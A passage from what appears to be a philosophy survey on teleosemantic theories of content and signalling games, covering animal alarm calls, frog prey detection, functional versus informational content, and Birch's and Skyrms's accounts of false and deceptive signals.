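Withrington argues that the same drift affects signals between animals, including the standard examples that Millikan's account seemed to handle well. A leopard that has just eaten is no danger to a vervet unless it has cubs to feed. Running up a tree therefore helped only when the leopard was hungry or had cubs, so by Millikan's procedure the leopard call should mean that a leopard which is hungry or has cubs is nearby. The table lists some of Withrington's other cases with the meanings that ethologists assign.

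| Signal | What makes the response worthwhile | What ethologists take it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Marmoset's "Call C" | There is food rich in protein | There are insects |
| Male stickleback's courtship dance | A fertile male is ready to mate | A male is ready to mate |
| Disc-winged bat's call from its roost | There is a place safe from predators | There is a roost here |

Marmosets give Call C when they see insects but not when they see fruit. If researchers play a recording of it, other marmosets search for insects in a place where they have found them before, even if none are there now. Disc-winged bats roost in rolled-up leaves and call from inside them to guide the rest of their group. The benefit, protein for the marmosets and safety for the bats, explains why each signal evolved, but it isn't what the senders respond to.

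Withrington's solution combines Millikan's requirement with one adapted from Neander. The content must be a condition that the receiver needed to succeed and that helped cause the sender to produce the signal on the occasions that explain its selection. If several conditions meet both requirements, the content is the one most closely connected with the benefit.

The candidates for the meaning of the frog's signal, in order of closeness to the benefit, are "food", "fly", "small moving object" and "small moving image on the retina". We rule out "food" because being nutritious has no effect on the frog's detector, which ignores food that doesn't move. But Withrington argues, against Neander, that being a fly does have an effect, since a living fly moves itself, which sets off the signal. So the signal means "fly". The kimu's state means "red", or "red grass" if the hill is red because of a special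 kind of grass.

The second test also covers causes other than perception. A male stickleback dances because hormones have brought it into breeding condition, so its dance can mean that it is ready to mate even if it doesn't perceive this. Infertility from disease or a genetic fault needn't affect the hormones, so fertility isn't part of the dance's meaning.

This gives sensible answers, but it depends on knowing which of a thing's properties cause the signal. A fly counts because its being a fly explains the movement that the frog detects. By the same reasoning, hunger explains why a python came out to hunt, and so why a vervet saw it and called. Withrington says that predators cause alarm calls by being the kind of animal they are, not by being hungry. But if we can trace the causes back to the fly's physiology, it isn't obvious why we must stop before the snake's hunger.

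### Asking the scientists

Withrington prefers "insects" to "protein" because ethologists say "insects", and have evidence for it that doesn't depend on any philosophical theory. Neander also holds that a theory of content gains support if it agrees with the contents that scientists ascribe. *How Frogs See the World* proposed this kind of test as a replacement for intuitions.

Neander and Withrington both appeal to the neuroethologist Jörg-Peter Ewert's research on toads but draw different conclusions. Neander takes it to show that toads represent wormlike things. Withrington points out that Ewert describes a toad as interpreting an artificial stimulus "as a prey animal", and argues that the wormlike features are only its means of recognising prey. Collier cites a later passage in which Ewert treats the wormlike object as explicitly represented and prey as implicit, and uses it to defend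 the view that toads represent both.

In *No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content*, presented at the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), Basile Jeannet concludes that scientists' ascriptions of content can't test these theories. To provide a test, scientists would have to ascribe the same content in the same circumstances, be reliable about content, and do both independently of the theory under test.

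Jeannet doubts that scientists' explicit statements meet the standard. Words such as "signal", "response" and "recognise" may or may not imply that something has content. Scientists also describe the same cells differently. Moths have A2 cells in their hearing system that help them avoid bats. Biologists describing these cells have mentioned bats' echolocation calls in one study, the risk of predation by bats in another and ultrasound in a third. A philosopher could cite the ultrasound study to support low contents or the predation study to support high contents.

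A philosopher might instead work out which content the scientists' explanation needs, whatever words they use. Jeannet argues that when Neander does this, she assumes what she is supposed to test. The research shows that the toad's cells respond to wormlike things and not to prey as such. To conclude that they *represent* wormlike things, we have to add that a state can represent only what it is causally sensitive to. That premise comes from Neander's theory, not from the research.

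Jeannet's examples are few, but other work suggests that the problem is widespread. Hacohen and Vishne (2024) argue that neuroscientists routinely treat a single neural state as representing several different things, and Buckner (2022) discusses disagreements over content among scientists who study animal behaviour. One response is to deny that there is an objective fact about content. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, holds that the inner states are real but that their content depends on what is useful for explanation. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues against Egan that content contributes substantively to neuroscientists' explanations.

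Withrington claims only that ethologists' ascriptions follow a stable pattern, not that ethologists are infallible or always agree. They usually describe an animal as recognising the thing its behaviour is directed at, such as prey, a predator or a mate. This pattern counts against some theories. Withrington knows of no ethologist who describes frogs as recognising nutrition, and nobody who studies vervets translates the leopard call as "hungry leopard". Jeannet also accepts that a theory of content shouldn't contradict our best scientific explanations. But a rule that excludes "hungry leopard" may still allow both "wormlike thing" and "prey", and supporters of either reading can quote toad researchers.

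## Calculating content from payoffs in signalling games

Nobody knows how often the ancestors of today's vervets met hungry leopards, or how much each escape was worth to them. In a mathematical model, we can stipulate these facts and calculate a signal's content from them. Philosophers have proposed several formulas for this calculation, which sometimes give different contents for the same signal.

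### The game

David Lewis generalised the lantern code into a simple game. The world is in one of several *states* (S1, S2 and so on), each with a known probability. The sender, like the sexton, sees the state and chooses a signal (M1, M2 and so on). The receiver, like Revere, sees only the signal and chooses an *act* (A1, A2 and so on). Each combination of act and state gives the sender and the receiver a *payoff*.

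Lewis's players chose their rules rationally, each knowing what the other was trying to do. In 1996 the philosopher Brian Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection, so that the game could also describe animals that don't reason. In both versions, we look for an *equilibrium*, a pair of rules where neither side can do better by changing only its own rule.

Suppose there are two equally likely states, S1 and S2, and both players get 1 unit if the receiver does A1 in S1 or A2 in S2, and nothing otherwise. If the sender uses M1 for S1 and M2 for S2, and the receiver responds to M1 with A1 and to M2 with A2, they succeed every time. They would do equally well if they swapped the two signals, so which signal goes with which state is a matter of convention. Game theorists call an equilibrium *separating* if the sender uses a different signal for each state.

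The players can also get stuck in a *pooling* equilibrium, in which the sender always sends M1 and the receiver ignores it. The receiver has no reason to respond to a signal that never varies, and the sender has no reason to vary a signal that the receiver ignores. In evolutionary models, populations often end up pooling if one state is much more likely than the other.

### Informational content, which can't be false

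In the book *Signals* (2010), Skyrms argued that information theory provides everything we need to describe the content of these signals. A signal carries information if the states have different probabilities given the signal from the ones they have otherwise. For each state S, Skyrms measures the difference as

log₂ [P(S | M) / P(S)]

and the list of these numbers is the signal's *informational content*. If there are four equally likely states and the sender uses M only in S2, the probability of S2 rises from 1/4 to 1, which gives log₂ 4 = 2. The other three probabilities fall to zero, which Skyrms writes as minus infinity.

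In *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, Godfrey-Smith (2012) suggests listing the new probabilities instead, which gives ⟨0, 1, 0, 0⟩. A receiver that knows how likely each state is can decide what to do, and gains nothing by also knowing how much the probabilities have changed. Shea and colleagues use this simpler list, but stipulate that a signal that leaves every probability unchanged has no informational content.

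For Skyrms, a signal also has *propositional* content if it rules out at least one state. This content is that one of the remaining states obtains, so a signal with the list ⟨0.5, 0.5, 0⟩ means "S1 or S2".

Birch shows in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that such content can never be false. A signal rules out S3 only if the probability of S3 given the signal is zero, which means the sender never uses the signal in S3. But the signal could be false only if the sender used it in S3 at least once.

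We could try to avoid this by saying that a signal rules out any state it makes very unlikely, say one with a probability of 1 per cent or less. Birch objects, for a reason that goes back to the philosopher Fred Dretske, that a signal could then mean that it is raining and also mean that it is windy, without meaning that it is raining and windy. This is because two independent facts that are each 99 per cent likely have only about a 98 per cent chance of both being true.

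Informational content also does not depend on what the receiver does. If the receiver chose the worst possible act every time, the signals would have the same informational content as if it always chose the best.

### The recipe for functional content

Shea and colleagues don't want to replace informational content. They add a second kind, *functional content*, which measures how much each state contributes to keeping a signal in use. A signal has functional content only if some process of selection maintains the equilibrium, and only if the receiver responds to the signal differently from at least one other. We can then calculate the content in five steps:

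1. Find the single act that would give the receiver the best average payoff if there were no signals. The average payoffs that this act gives the sender and the receiver are their *baselines*.
2. Take each state in which the sender uses the signal, and work out how far the receiver's response raises each player's payoff above their baseline. If either player is not above their baseline, the state scores zero.
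3. If both are above, take the smaller of the two gains.
4. Multiply it by the probability of the state given the signal.
5. Divide each result by the total, so that the final numbers add up to one.

Before the final division, the score of a state S in which both players gain is

P(S | M) × min(receiver's payoff − receiver's baseline, sender's payoff − sender's baseline).

The smaller gain is meant to capture the overlap between the players' interests. If the receiver's response to the signal varies, we average over its responses. If senders and receivers belong to separate populations, we first rescale the payoffs so that each side's highest payoff is 1, because otherwise the comparison between their gains would depend on the units.

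Shea and colleagues imagine a vervet call that is mostly useful when there are snakes nearby but also gives some protection against wild dogs. In this example, 60 per cent of the calls occur when there is a snake and 40 per cent when there are dogs (all the numbers here are invented). The call raises the receiver's payoff above the baseline by 10 units and the caller's by 5 when there is a snake, and by 3 and 4 units respectively when there are dogs. Multiplying the smaller gain in each case by the share of calls gives 0.6 × 5 = 3 for snakes and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for dogs. Dividing each score by their total gives a functional content of 0.71 for snakes and 0.29 for dogs. These numbers measure how much each state contributes to keeping the call in use, not how probable it is, so the figure for snakes is 0.71 even though a snake is present for only 60 per cent of the calls.

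### Three states and only two signals

One of the paper's examples, which comes from Skyrms, has three equally likely states but only two signals. The sender and the receiver always get the same payoff, so we only need one number for each combination:

| State | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| S2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| S3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The players do best if the sender sends M1 in S1 and S2 and M2 in S3, and the receiver responds to M1 with A1 and to M2 with A3. This gives them an average payoff of 7. The receiver never performs A2, even though A2 is the best act in S2.

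Without signals, A1 and A2 would each give an average of about 3.7 and A3 would give 4, so the baseline is 4. When the sender uses M1 in S1, both players get 7, which is 3 above the baseline. When the sender uses M1 in S2, they get 4, which equals the baseline, so S2 scores zero. The functional content of M1 is therefore ⟨1, 0, 0⟩, that is, "S1", while its informational content is ⟨0.5, 0.5, 0⟩, that is, "S1 or S2".

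This seems to imply that M1 is false half the time, because half its uses are in S2. Yet Shea and colleagues say that a later example, about deception, is the first of their cases in which a signal is ever false. They conclude that the signal in that example is false because its functional content is S1 and the sender has used it in S2. The same is true here, so by their own reasoning M1 is false in S2.

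They could accept this result and point out that the falsehood is harmless. Both players want the same thing and can't do better with only two signals. But it is odd to say that a sender following the best possible rule is wrong a third of the time.

Another response would be to change the baseline. Without signals, the receiver would do A3 and get nothing in S2, so M1 raises the payoff in S2 from 0 to 4. The recipe misses this gain because it compares the 4 with an average over all three states. If we compared it with what the receiver would have got in S2 without signals, M1 would mean "S1 or S2" and would never be false. But M2 would then have no content. It leads the receiver to do A3 in S3, which the receiver would have done without signals, so it doesn't raise the payoff. This seems worse than the original problem, because M2 is the clearest signal in the game.

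Godfrey-Smith's earlier idea of a *maintaining* use gives some support to leaving S2 out. Some uses of a signal help to sustain it, while others would destroy it if they became more common. If S2 became more than three and a half times as likely as S1, the receiver would do better to respond to M1 with A2, and the equilibrium would collapse. More frequent uses in S1 would not cause this.

However, Franke's *An adaptationist criterion for signal meaning* shows that the test isn't reliable. In a game where the sender merely withholds some detail, the receiver would also change its response if one of the states covered by the signal became common enough, yet Godfrey-Smith counts all those uses as maintaining. Franke proposes asking instead why the rules evolved. A signal means a state if senders came to use it in that state because of how receivers responded, and receivers came to respond that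 way because senders used it in that state. Franke admits to having no precise account of this "because", so the proposal doesn't give us a way to calculate content.

The same problem arises in another of the paper's examples, which has three equally likely states and three signals. Both players get 1 unit if the receiver's act matches the state and nothing otherwise. The sender uses M1 in both S1 and S2, and the receiver responds to M1 with A1 in a proportion *y* of cases and with A2 in the rest. The baseline is 1/3, so the gain is *y* − 1/3 in S1 and 2/3 − *y* in S2. If *y* is 0.5, M1 means S1 and S2 equally. If *y* is 0.6, the weights are 0.8 for S1 and 0.2 for S2. Once *y* reaches 2/3, M1 means only S1, so its uses in S2 become false. But the receiver succeeds in half of its responses to M1 whatever *y* is, so *y* could drift from 0.5 to 0.7 without changing either player's average payoff.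 It is hard to see why such a drift should make true signals false.

### Males that exaggerate their quality

The deception example fits the recipe better. The senders are males of high or low quality, and the receivers are females deciding whether to mate with them. Males always want to mate, but females only want to mate with high-quality males. The payoffs, before the cost of signalling, are:

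| Male's quality | The female mates | The female refuses |
|---|---|---|
| High (S1) | male 2, female 2 | male 1, female 1 |
| Low (S2) | male 2, female 0 | male 1, female 1 |

Males can send a display, M1, or a signal, M2, which amounts to sending nothing and doesn't affect their payoff. Displaying reduces a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 of a unit and a low-quality male's by 1/2. In one equilibrium, high-quality males always display, low-quality males sometimes do, and females accept half of the displaying males and none of the others. Displaying therefore gives a male an even chance of an extra unit, so on average a low-quality male neither gains nor loses by displaying, while a high-quality male gains 1/4.

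Females must also be indifferent between accepting and refusing a male that displays, or they wouldn't do both. This requires half of the displays to come from high-quality males. If 20 of every 100 males are high-quality (an invented figure), all 20 display, and so do 20 of the 80 low-quality males.

Informational content doesn't explain why those 20 low-quality males seem to be lying. The content of the display is ⟨0.5, 0.5⟩, which rules nothing out, so the display asserts no proposition that could be false. Godfrey-Smith suggests measuring how far informational content is from the truth by −log₂ P(actual state | M). This gives 1 bit for both low-quality and high-quality males, because each quality has a probability of 0.5 given the display. On this measure, an honest display is no more accurate than a dishonest one.

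Skyrms's notion of *misinformation* does separate them. A signal carries misinformation if it makes the actual state less likely or some other state more likely. The display raises the probability of high quality from 0.2 to 0.5, so it carries misinformation if the male is of low quality. But misinformation isn't the same as falsehood. In the game with two signals, M1 raises the probabilities of both S1 and S2, so it carries misinformation every time the sender uses it, even when it leads to the best possible act.

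Without signals, females would refuse every male, so both baselines are 1. A female who accepts half of the males that display gets an average payoff of 1.5 from the high-quality ones and 0.5 from the low-quality ones. Only the high-quality males raise her above her baseline, and they benefit too, because they gain more from mating than they lose by displaying. The functional content of the display is therefore ⟨1, 0⟩, or "high-quality male", and a display by a low-quality male is false. Shea and colleagues call it deception if the female mates with him, because he gains and she loses, and attempted deception if she refuses.

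Fallis and Lewis (2021), in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, describe a similar puzzle about mimicry. An animal that receives a mimic's signal learns something true, that the sender is either the real thing or a mimic, so it is hard to see how the signal misleads it. Fallis and Lewis argue that earlier accounts of content are wrong about whether some signals are deceptive, and propose a new account.

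### Cases where the recipe gives no answer

Functional content depends on both players doing better than they would without signals, but this doesn't happen at every equilibrium. One example comes from the *Philip Sidney game*, named after a poet who is said to have given his water to another wounded soldier while dying himself. The sender is either healthy or needy, and can send a signal that lowers its own chance of survival. The receiver can help the sender, which lowers the receiver's chance of survival. Help benefits a needy sender more than a healthy one, and the two players are relatives, so each has some stake in the other's survival.

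In 1997 Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann showed that this game can have separating equilibria in which signalling leaves both relatives worse off than if the signals were uninformative and the receiver always did whatever was best on average. Neither can do better by changing only its own rule. The signals match the states perfectly, but there is no state in which both players do better than their baselines, so the recipe gives the signals no functional content. Shea and colleagues could accept this, since functional content is supposed to reflect successful coordination. They also suggest comparing the equilibrium with nearby situations in which both players do worse, but don't develop the idea.

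Another difficulty is that the two players may benefit from a signal in different states. In an example that a referee suggested to Shea and colleagues, there are four equally likely states, and the sender uses M1 in S1 and S2 and M2 in S3 and S4. Each player's baseline payoff is 2. The receiver's response to M1 gives the sender 5 and the receiver nothing in S1, and the reverse in S2. M2 works the same way in the other two states. Both players average 2.5, so both benefit from having the signals, but they are never both above baseline in the same state. M1 therefore has the content S1 for the sender and S2 for the receiver, but no joint content.

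The obvious remedy is to treat "S1 or S2" as a single state, since both players have an interest in distinguishing it from the other two states. Shea and colleagues consider this but can't find a rule for when to combine states. If we could always combine states that share a signal, the sender would never seem to leave anything out.

### Birch's nearest separating equilibrium

Birch keeps Skyrms's definition of propositional content but applies it to the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's actual behaviour. On this proposal, a signal's content is the information it *would* carry at that equilibrium. Each signal occurs in exactly one state there, so the content is definite. The signal can still be false because the population may not be at that equilibrium.

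Birch prefers this to explaining false signals as failures of biological function. A low-quality male that fools a female is not malfunctioning, since the false signal is how he gets to mate. Birch also doubts that any signal has the function of ruling out a state. Real signals almost never do this, and selection only requires them to change the probabilities enough to be useful.

If the game has separating equilibria but the population hasn't reached one, we look for the one closest to the senders' and receivers' current rules. If the game has none, we look for the smallest change to the costs and benefits that would create one. Birch applies the second method to an equilibrium of the Philip Sidney game in which needy senders always signal and healthy ones sometimes do. For realistic costs and benefits, the nearest separating equilibrium is usually the one in which only needy senders signal.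 The signal therefore means "needy", and healthy senders that use it signal falsely.

The method gives a plausible answer for the display as well. If displaying took more than 1 unit off a low-quality male's payoff, he would do better not to display, even if females accepted every male that did. Only high-quality males would then display. Birch therefore agrees with Shea and colleagues that the display means "high-quality male".

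They disagree about the game with three states and two signals. It has no separating equilibrium, because the sender has too few signals. Adding a third signal could create one, but we can't tell whether M1 would then go with S1 or S2. Birch acknowledges the problem using an example with 100 states and 99 signals, 98 of which each go with a single state. It would be strange to conclude that those 98 signals have no content just because the last two states share the remaining signal.

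Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, find a case where Birch's rule gives a definite answer that looks wrong. The sender uses M1 in both S1 and S2. In S3 it uses M2 in 1 per cent of cases and M3 in the rest. The receiver nearly always responds to M1 as if S1 obtained, and always responds to M2 and M3 as if S3 did. The easiest way to reach a separating equilibrium is to reassign the rarely used M2 to S2. Birch's rule therefore implies that M2 means S2, although both sender and receiver use it only for S3. The functional content of M2 is S3, which seems clearly better.

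Skyrms and Barrett's own proposal is to look only at contexts in which the sender and receiver share an interest. The shepherd boy's cries of "Wolf!" still mean that there is a wolf, however often he lies, because we take the word's meaning from occasions when the speaker and the hearers both want the hearers to know the truth. Similarly, we take the meaning of the *Photinus* mating flash from the females that want to mate and ignore the *Photuris* females that want a meal. The flash then means that a *Photinus* female is ready to mate. They point out that the recipe for functional content gives the same answer, because the males benefit only when the flash comes from a female of their own species.

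It is less clear how Skyrms and Barrett's proposal would work for the display, because the male is signalling his quality, which also determines whether his interests match the female's. High-quality males all display, so if we look only at them, the display carries no information about quality.

All these proposals start from a list of states that the modeller has to choose. Vervets sometimes give the leopard call when they see a cheetah. If we list leopards and cheetahs as separate states, the vervets aren't at a separating equilibrium, but they may be if we list "large cat" as one state. Birch calls this the *partition problem* and doesn't claim to have solved it. We could treat two situations as the same state if every act has the same payoff in both, but in the wild, small differences in the environment often affect payoffs slightly, so we would have far too many states. Because of the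 partition problem, we also can't use these games to settle whether a frog's signal means "fly" or "food". If every fly in the model is food, both descriptions apply to the same state.

### Whether sender and receiver must cooperate

The recipe requires both players to do better than their baselines, so it assumes, as Millikan's theory does, that signals evolve between cooperating mechanisms. The usual argument is that receivers would evolve to ignore a signal if they didn't benefit from it, and senders would stop sending it if they didn't benefit from the response. Godfrey-Smith explains that signalling breaks down when the players' interests are completely opposed, because the receiver would use any useful information against the sender, and the sender would exploit the receiver's reliance on its signals.

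In *Signaling without Cooperation*, Artiga defends the requirement but stresses that it doesn't demand complete agreement. The sender and receiver can compete in some respects, and each can do less well than it might. Each need only get some benefit from the other's activity, but that benefit must help explain why selection favoured its side of the system.

Kim Sterelny and Ulrich Stegmann have objected that the *Photuris* female and the male she eats don't cooperate at all, although her flash seems to mean that a *Photinus* female is ready to mate. Selection didn't favour her light organ for producing that flash when a *Photinus* female is ready to mate, so doing this doesn't seem to be one of the organ's functions.

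Artiga offers three possible replies. One is that the predator's flash isn't a signal, and the male mistakes it for one. Artiga compares this to the case of blister beetle larvae, which gather into a clump that looks and smells like a female bee. A male bee tries to mate with the clump, and the larvae attach themselves to him and ride to the nest. We can explain the bee's mistake without supposing that the clump is a bee, so perhaps we can explain the firefly's mistake without supposing that the flash is a signal.

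Alternatively, the predator's flash may be a copy that inherits its content from the original. If *Photinus* females began to flash more brightly, selection would probably favour *Photuris* females that did the same. Artiga argues that this makes the two flashes members of one biological kind, because a causal process maintains their shared properties, much as reproduction maintains those of peaches. The cooperation between male and female *Photinus* then gives content to every flash of that kind, including the predator's.

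Artiga's boldest suggestion is that the light-producing mechanisms of the two species belong to the same kind, and so share the function of flashing when a *Photinus* female is ready to mate. The predator's mechanism would then fail in one of its functions whenever it lures a male. Artiga replies that this only means the flash is false, and that the mechanism can have another function, catching prey, which it performs perfectly. Artiga admits that classifying the mechanisms this way would have significant consequences for biology.

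These replies differ on whether the predator's flash is false. If the flash isn't a signal, it isn't false, just as the clump of larvae isn't. Withrington follows Millikan in counting mimics' flashes among the untrue ones, which fits the second and third replies better. The deception model uses M1 for the displays of both high-quality and low-quality males, which assumes that they are the same signal. That assumption is reasonable for males of one species using the same display, but for two species of firefly it needs an argument like Artiga's.

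Stegmann would drop the cooperation requirement and let a signal's content depend on which receiver uses it. Jumping spiders, for example, find wolf spiders to eat by watching for their courtship displays. On Stegmann's view, a display that only a jumping spider sees means that food is nearby, whereas Artiga holds that it still means a male is ready to mate. Mann (2018), in *Consequences of a Functional Account of Information*, offers a way to describe what the jumping spider gets without giving the display a second content. On this account, a signal between two cooperating animals is only a *natural sign* for an eavesdropper, like smoke from a fire, so it can be useful to the eavesdropper without being true or false for it.

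The deception example also shows how weak the cooperation requirement has to be. On average, the females gain half a unit from each high-quality male that displays and lose half a unit from each low-quality one. Since there are equal numbers of each, the females do no better overall than if they refused every male. But they don't evolve to ignore the display, because if they became choosier, fewer low-quality males would find it worth displaying, and the display would become a better guide to quality. The females keep responding because they benefit from *some* displays.

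## What the fitness-maximising rule says, and how changing the payoffs changes the meaning

When a female can only accept or refuse a male, and he can only be of high or low quality, it is easy to say when accepting him is a success. Most behaviour has more than two possible outcomes, so it is less clear which one the signal is about. One way to decide is to follow the *fitness-maximising rule* and interpret the signal as reporting the condition under which the response to it would maximise fitness.

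No single text fixes what this rule requires. Papineau comes close to stating it when he says that a vervet's call represents the circumstance in which the response would be "appropriate to its survival". But an act can be appropriate because it is the best thing to do or merely because it is better than nothing. "Maximise" isn't much clearer, because it depends on what we compare. We could take one state of the world and compare the response with the other things the animal might do in it, or we could take the response and compare how it turns out in different states. There are at least four readings:

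1. *Best act.* The signal means the states in which the response is the best act available.
2. *Highest payoff.* The signal means the state in which the response earns the most.
3. *Above baseline.* The signal means the states in which the response earns more than the animal would get on average without the signal.
4. *Largest contribution.* The signal means the state that adds the most to the average payoff from responding. This depends on how common the state is as well as on what the response earns in it.

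The list is only a way of sorting the possibilities. It doesn't come from the literature, and neither do the payoffs in the frog example that follows.

### One frog, three meanings

Suppose a frog's signal has just fired. Staying still has a payoff of zero, and the payoff from snapping depends on what is in front of the frog.

| What is there | Probability given the signal | Payoff from snapping | Contribution to the average |
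|---|---|---|---|
| Fat fly | 0.05 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary fly | 0.60 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Pellet | 0.15 | −2 | −0.3 |
| Nothing | 0.20 | −1 | −0.2 |

The contributions add up to 3.7, so the frog does well to snap whenever the signal fires.

On the best-act reading, the signal means "fly", because snapping is better than staying still if there is a fly of either sort and worse if there isn't. The above-baseline reading gives the same answer. Most of the time there is nothing within the frog's reach, so without the signal it would do best never to snap. Its baseline is therefore zero, and snapping gives a payoff above zero only when there is a fly.

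On the highest-payoff reading, the signal means "fat fly". It is true only 5 times in 100, and the 60 snaps in 100 that catch an ordinary fly count as mistakes even though they feed the frog. On the largest-contribution reading, the signal means "ordinary fly", so a frog that catches a fat one has misrepresented it. The recipe for functional content avoids both problems by using the baseline to decide which states count and the contributions to decide how much each one counts. It gives fat flies a weight of 0.14 and ordinary flies 0.86.

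The highest-payoff reading gets worse if we describe the flies in more detail. Suppose that a quarter of the fat flies are full of eggs and earn the frog 15 units, while the others earn 11. The average for fat flies is still 12, but the signal now means "fat fly full of eggs". If some of those are easier to swallow than others, it means "fat fly full of eggs that is easy to swallow". Each time we split the best state into better and worse cases, the content becomes more specific and the signal is true less often, until it would be true only of the best meal any frog could have.

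Splitting states is also a problem for the largest-contribution reading. Suppose the ordinary flies belong to seven equally common species, all worth 6 units. Each species then contributes about 0.51 to the average, which is less than the 0.6 from fat flies. On this reading, the signal's meaning changes from "ordinary fly" to "fat fly", although the frog and its food haven't changed. The best-act and above-baseline readings still give "fly", because snapping at any of the seven species earns more than zero.

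Harms (2010), in *Determining truth conditions in signaling games*, suggests that we describe states of the world only in terms of the stimuli and payoffs that drive evolution, so that we don't assume every animal's signals represent the categories of our own science. If the seven species look alike to the frog and feed it equally well, they count as one state, and the signal means "ordinary fly" again. But this doesn't help the highest-payoff reading, since the flies full of eggs are still worth more.

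### A response that is never the best one

The best-act reading gives a sensible answer for the frog, but it fails when the receiver hedges. Shea and colleagues describe a game, taken from Skyrms, in which the players' interests only partly agree. The game has three equally likely states. The first number in each cell is the sender's payoff and the second is the receiver's.

| State | A1 | A2 | A3 |
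|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| S2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| S3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

At one equilibrium, the sender uses M1 in both S1 and S2, and the receiver responds with A3. When the receiver gets M1, it knows that the state is S1 or S2 but not which. A3 is the right response because it earns the receiver 8 in either state, while A1 and A2 would each earn it 10 in one state and nothing in the other, an average of 5.

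Yet A3 isn't the receiver's best act in any state. The receiver would do better with A1 in S1 and A2 in S2, so M1 has no content on the best-act reading. The above-baseline reading handles this case better. Without signals, the receiver would always choose A2, which gives it an average of 6.67 and the sender an average of 4. A3 gives both players more than these averages in S1 and in S2, so M1 means "S1 or S2".

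Using the sender's payoffs saves the best-act reading here, since A3 is the sender's best act in both states, but it doesn't work when receivers hedge even though the sender has no reason to conceal the state. Here the sender does have a reason, because if it distinguished the states, the receiver would switch to A1 or A2 and the sender would get 2 instead of 10. But a monkey might hear an alarm call from a young animal that can't tell leopards from eagles, and hide in a thick bush, which is fairly safe from both. A tree would be safer from the leopard and open ground with a clear view might be safer from the eagle, and the caller and the hearer rank these options the same way. The bush isn't the best place for either of them in either state.

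Another possible repair is to ask whether the response is best *on average* under some condition. This gives M1 the right content, because A3 is the receiver's best act on average given that the state is S1 or S2, but it also accepts conditions that are too broad. At an equilibrium, the receiver's response to a signal is always the best on average given all the states in which the sender uses it, because otherwise the receiver could do better by changing its rule. The condition "one of the states in which the sender uses this signal" therefore always passes, and a signal with that content is never false. Snapping earns the frog 3.7 on average when we include the pellets and the empty air, so "whatever sets off the signal" would pass too, which is the disjunction problem again.

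The two readings that pick a single state don't handle hedging well either. A3 earns the receiver 8 in both S1 and S2, so the two states are tied. If we raise the receiver's payoff from A3 in S1 to 8.1, M1 means "S1" on both the highest-payoff and the largest-contribution readings, and every use of it in S2 becomes false. Under the recipe for functional content, the same change only moves the weights from 0.5 each to 0.52 for S1 and 0.48 for S2.

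### Scoring the same meal by calories and by offspring

So far we have given the frog's payoffs in units of "fitness" without saying what they measure. Suppose they measure calories, with the losses standing for wasted effort. Now suppose that a third of the ordinary flies carry a parasite. The parasite doesn't change the calories in the meal, so an infected fly still scores 6. But it makes the frog less fertile, so if we score meals by their effect on the number of offspring instead, an infected fly scores −3. For simplicity, we leave the other scores unchanged.

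When the signal fires, the probability of an infected fly is 0.2 and the probability of a healthy ordinary fly is 0.4. Snapping then earns an average of 3.7 when we count calories and 1.9 when we count offspring, so the frog should snap in either case. But on both the best-act and above-baseline readings, the signal's content depends on which we count. It means "fly" if we count calories, and is true 65 times in 100, but means "fly without the parasite" if we count offspring, and is true 45 times in 100. When the frog eats an infected fly, its signal is therefore true if we count calories and false if we count offspring.

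We can't find out which content is right by watching the frog. The content changes as soon as an infected fly's offspring score drops below zero, but the best behaviour doesn't change until that score drops below −12.5, when the losses from infected flies outweigh all the frog's other gains from snapping. Between these two values, a frog that maximises calories and one that maximises offspring behave identically. We can't work out which score to use from the arithmetic either.

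Hoffman and Singh (2012) point out that fitness depends on the organism, its state and the type of action as well as on the state of the world. A frog that has already eaten all it can digest gains nothing from another fly and wastes the effort of catching it. If we include how full the frog is in the states, the signal means "fly, and I have room for it". If we leave that out and average over full and hungry frogs, the signal means "fly". This resembles the problem of the hungry leopard, except that the extra condition is about the receiver.

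### Adding a bonus that nobody can influence

In the parasite example, the change in payoffs was at least relevant to snapping. But some of the readings assign a new content even when payoffs change in a way that gives nobody a reason to act differently.

An example is the game with three equally likely states and only two signals. In state S1, both players got 7 from act A1, 0 from A2 and 2 from A3. The same acts gave them 4, 6 and 0 in S2, and 0, 5 and 10 in S3. The sender used signal M1 in both S1 and S2, and the receiver responded to it with A1. The functional content of M1 was "S1".

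Now add 3 to every payoff in S2, so that the acts earn 7, 9 and 3. S2 might be a spell of mild weather in which both players do better whichever act is chosen. The players can't make S2 more likely, and the bonus is the same for every act, so neither has a new reason to change its rule. The equilibria and the ranking of rules by payoff stay the same. But the baseline, which is the average payoff of the best act without signals (still A3), rises from 4 to 5. A1 now earns 7 in both S1 and S2, which is 2 above the baseline. The functional content of M1 therefore changes from "S1" to "S1 or S2", with equal weights.

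A larger bonus has a stranger effect:

| Added to every payoff in S2 | Baseline | Gain from A1 in S1 | Gain from A1 in S2 | What M1 means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | S1 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | S1 or S2 |
| 9 | 7 | 0 | 6 | S2 |

With a bonus of 9, M1 means only "S2", although A1 isn't the best act in S2. Adding 18 raises the baseline to 10, which is exactly what the receiver's response to M2 earns in S3. M2, which was the clearest signal in the game, therefore loses its content.

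This seems to be a serious fault in the baseline, because the bonus does not help keep the signal in use. It still affects the recipe's result, because the recipe compares a payoff in one state with an average over all states. The highest-payoff and largest-contribution readings have the same fault because they also compare payoffs across states. With a bonus of more than 3, M1 means "S2" on both. The best-act reading avoids the fault because it only compares acts within a state, and on that reading M1 means "S1" whatever the bonus. The bonus doesn't change the equilibria, so it doesn't change the result of Birch's method, but that method gave no clear meaning for M1 even without the bonus.

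If we compared A1's payoff with what the receiver would have earned in the same state without signals, the bonus wouldn't affect the baseline comparison either, because it raises both payoffs equally. M1 would then mean "S1 or S2" with or without the bonus.

The drawback of this state-by-state baseline, as before, is that M2 has no content, because it leads the receiver to do what it would have done anyway. A frog's signal to snap would also have no content if flies were so dense that, without signals, the frog would do best to snap all the time. Only a signal to stay still could then have content.

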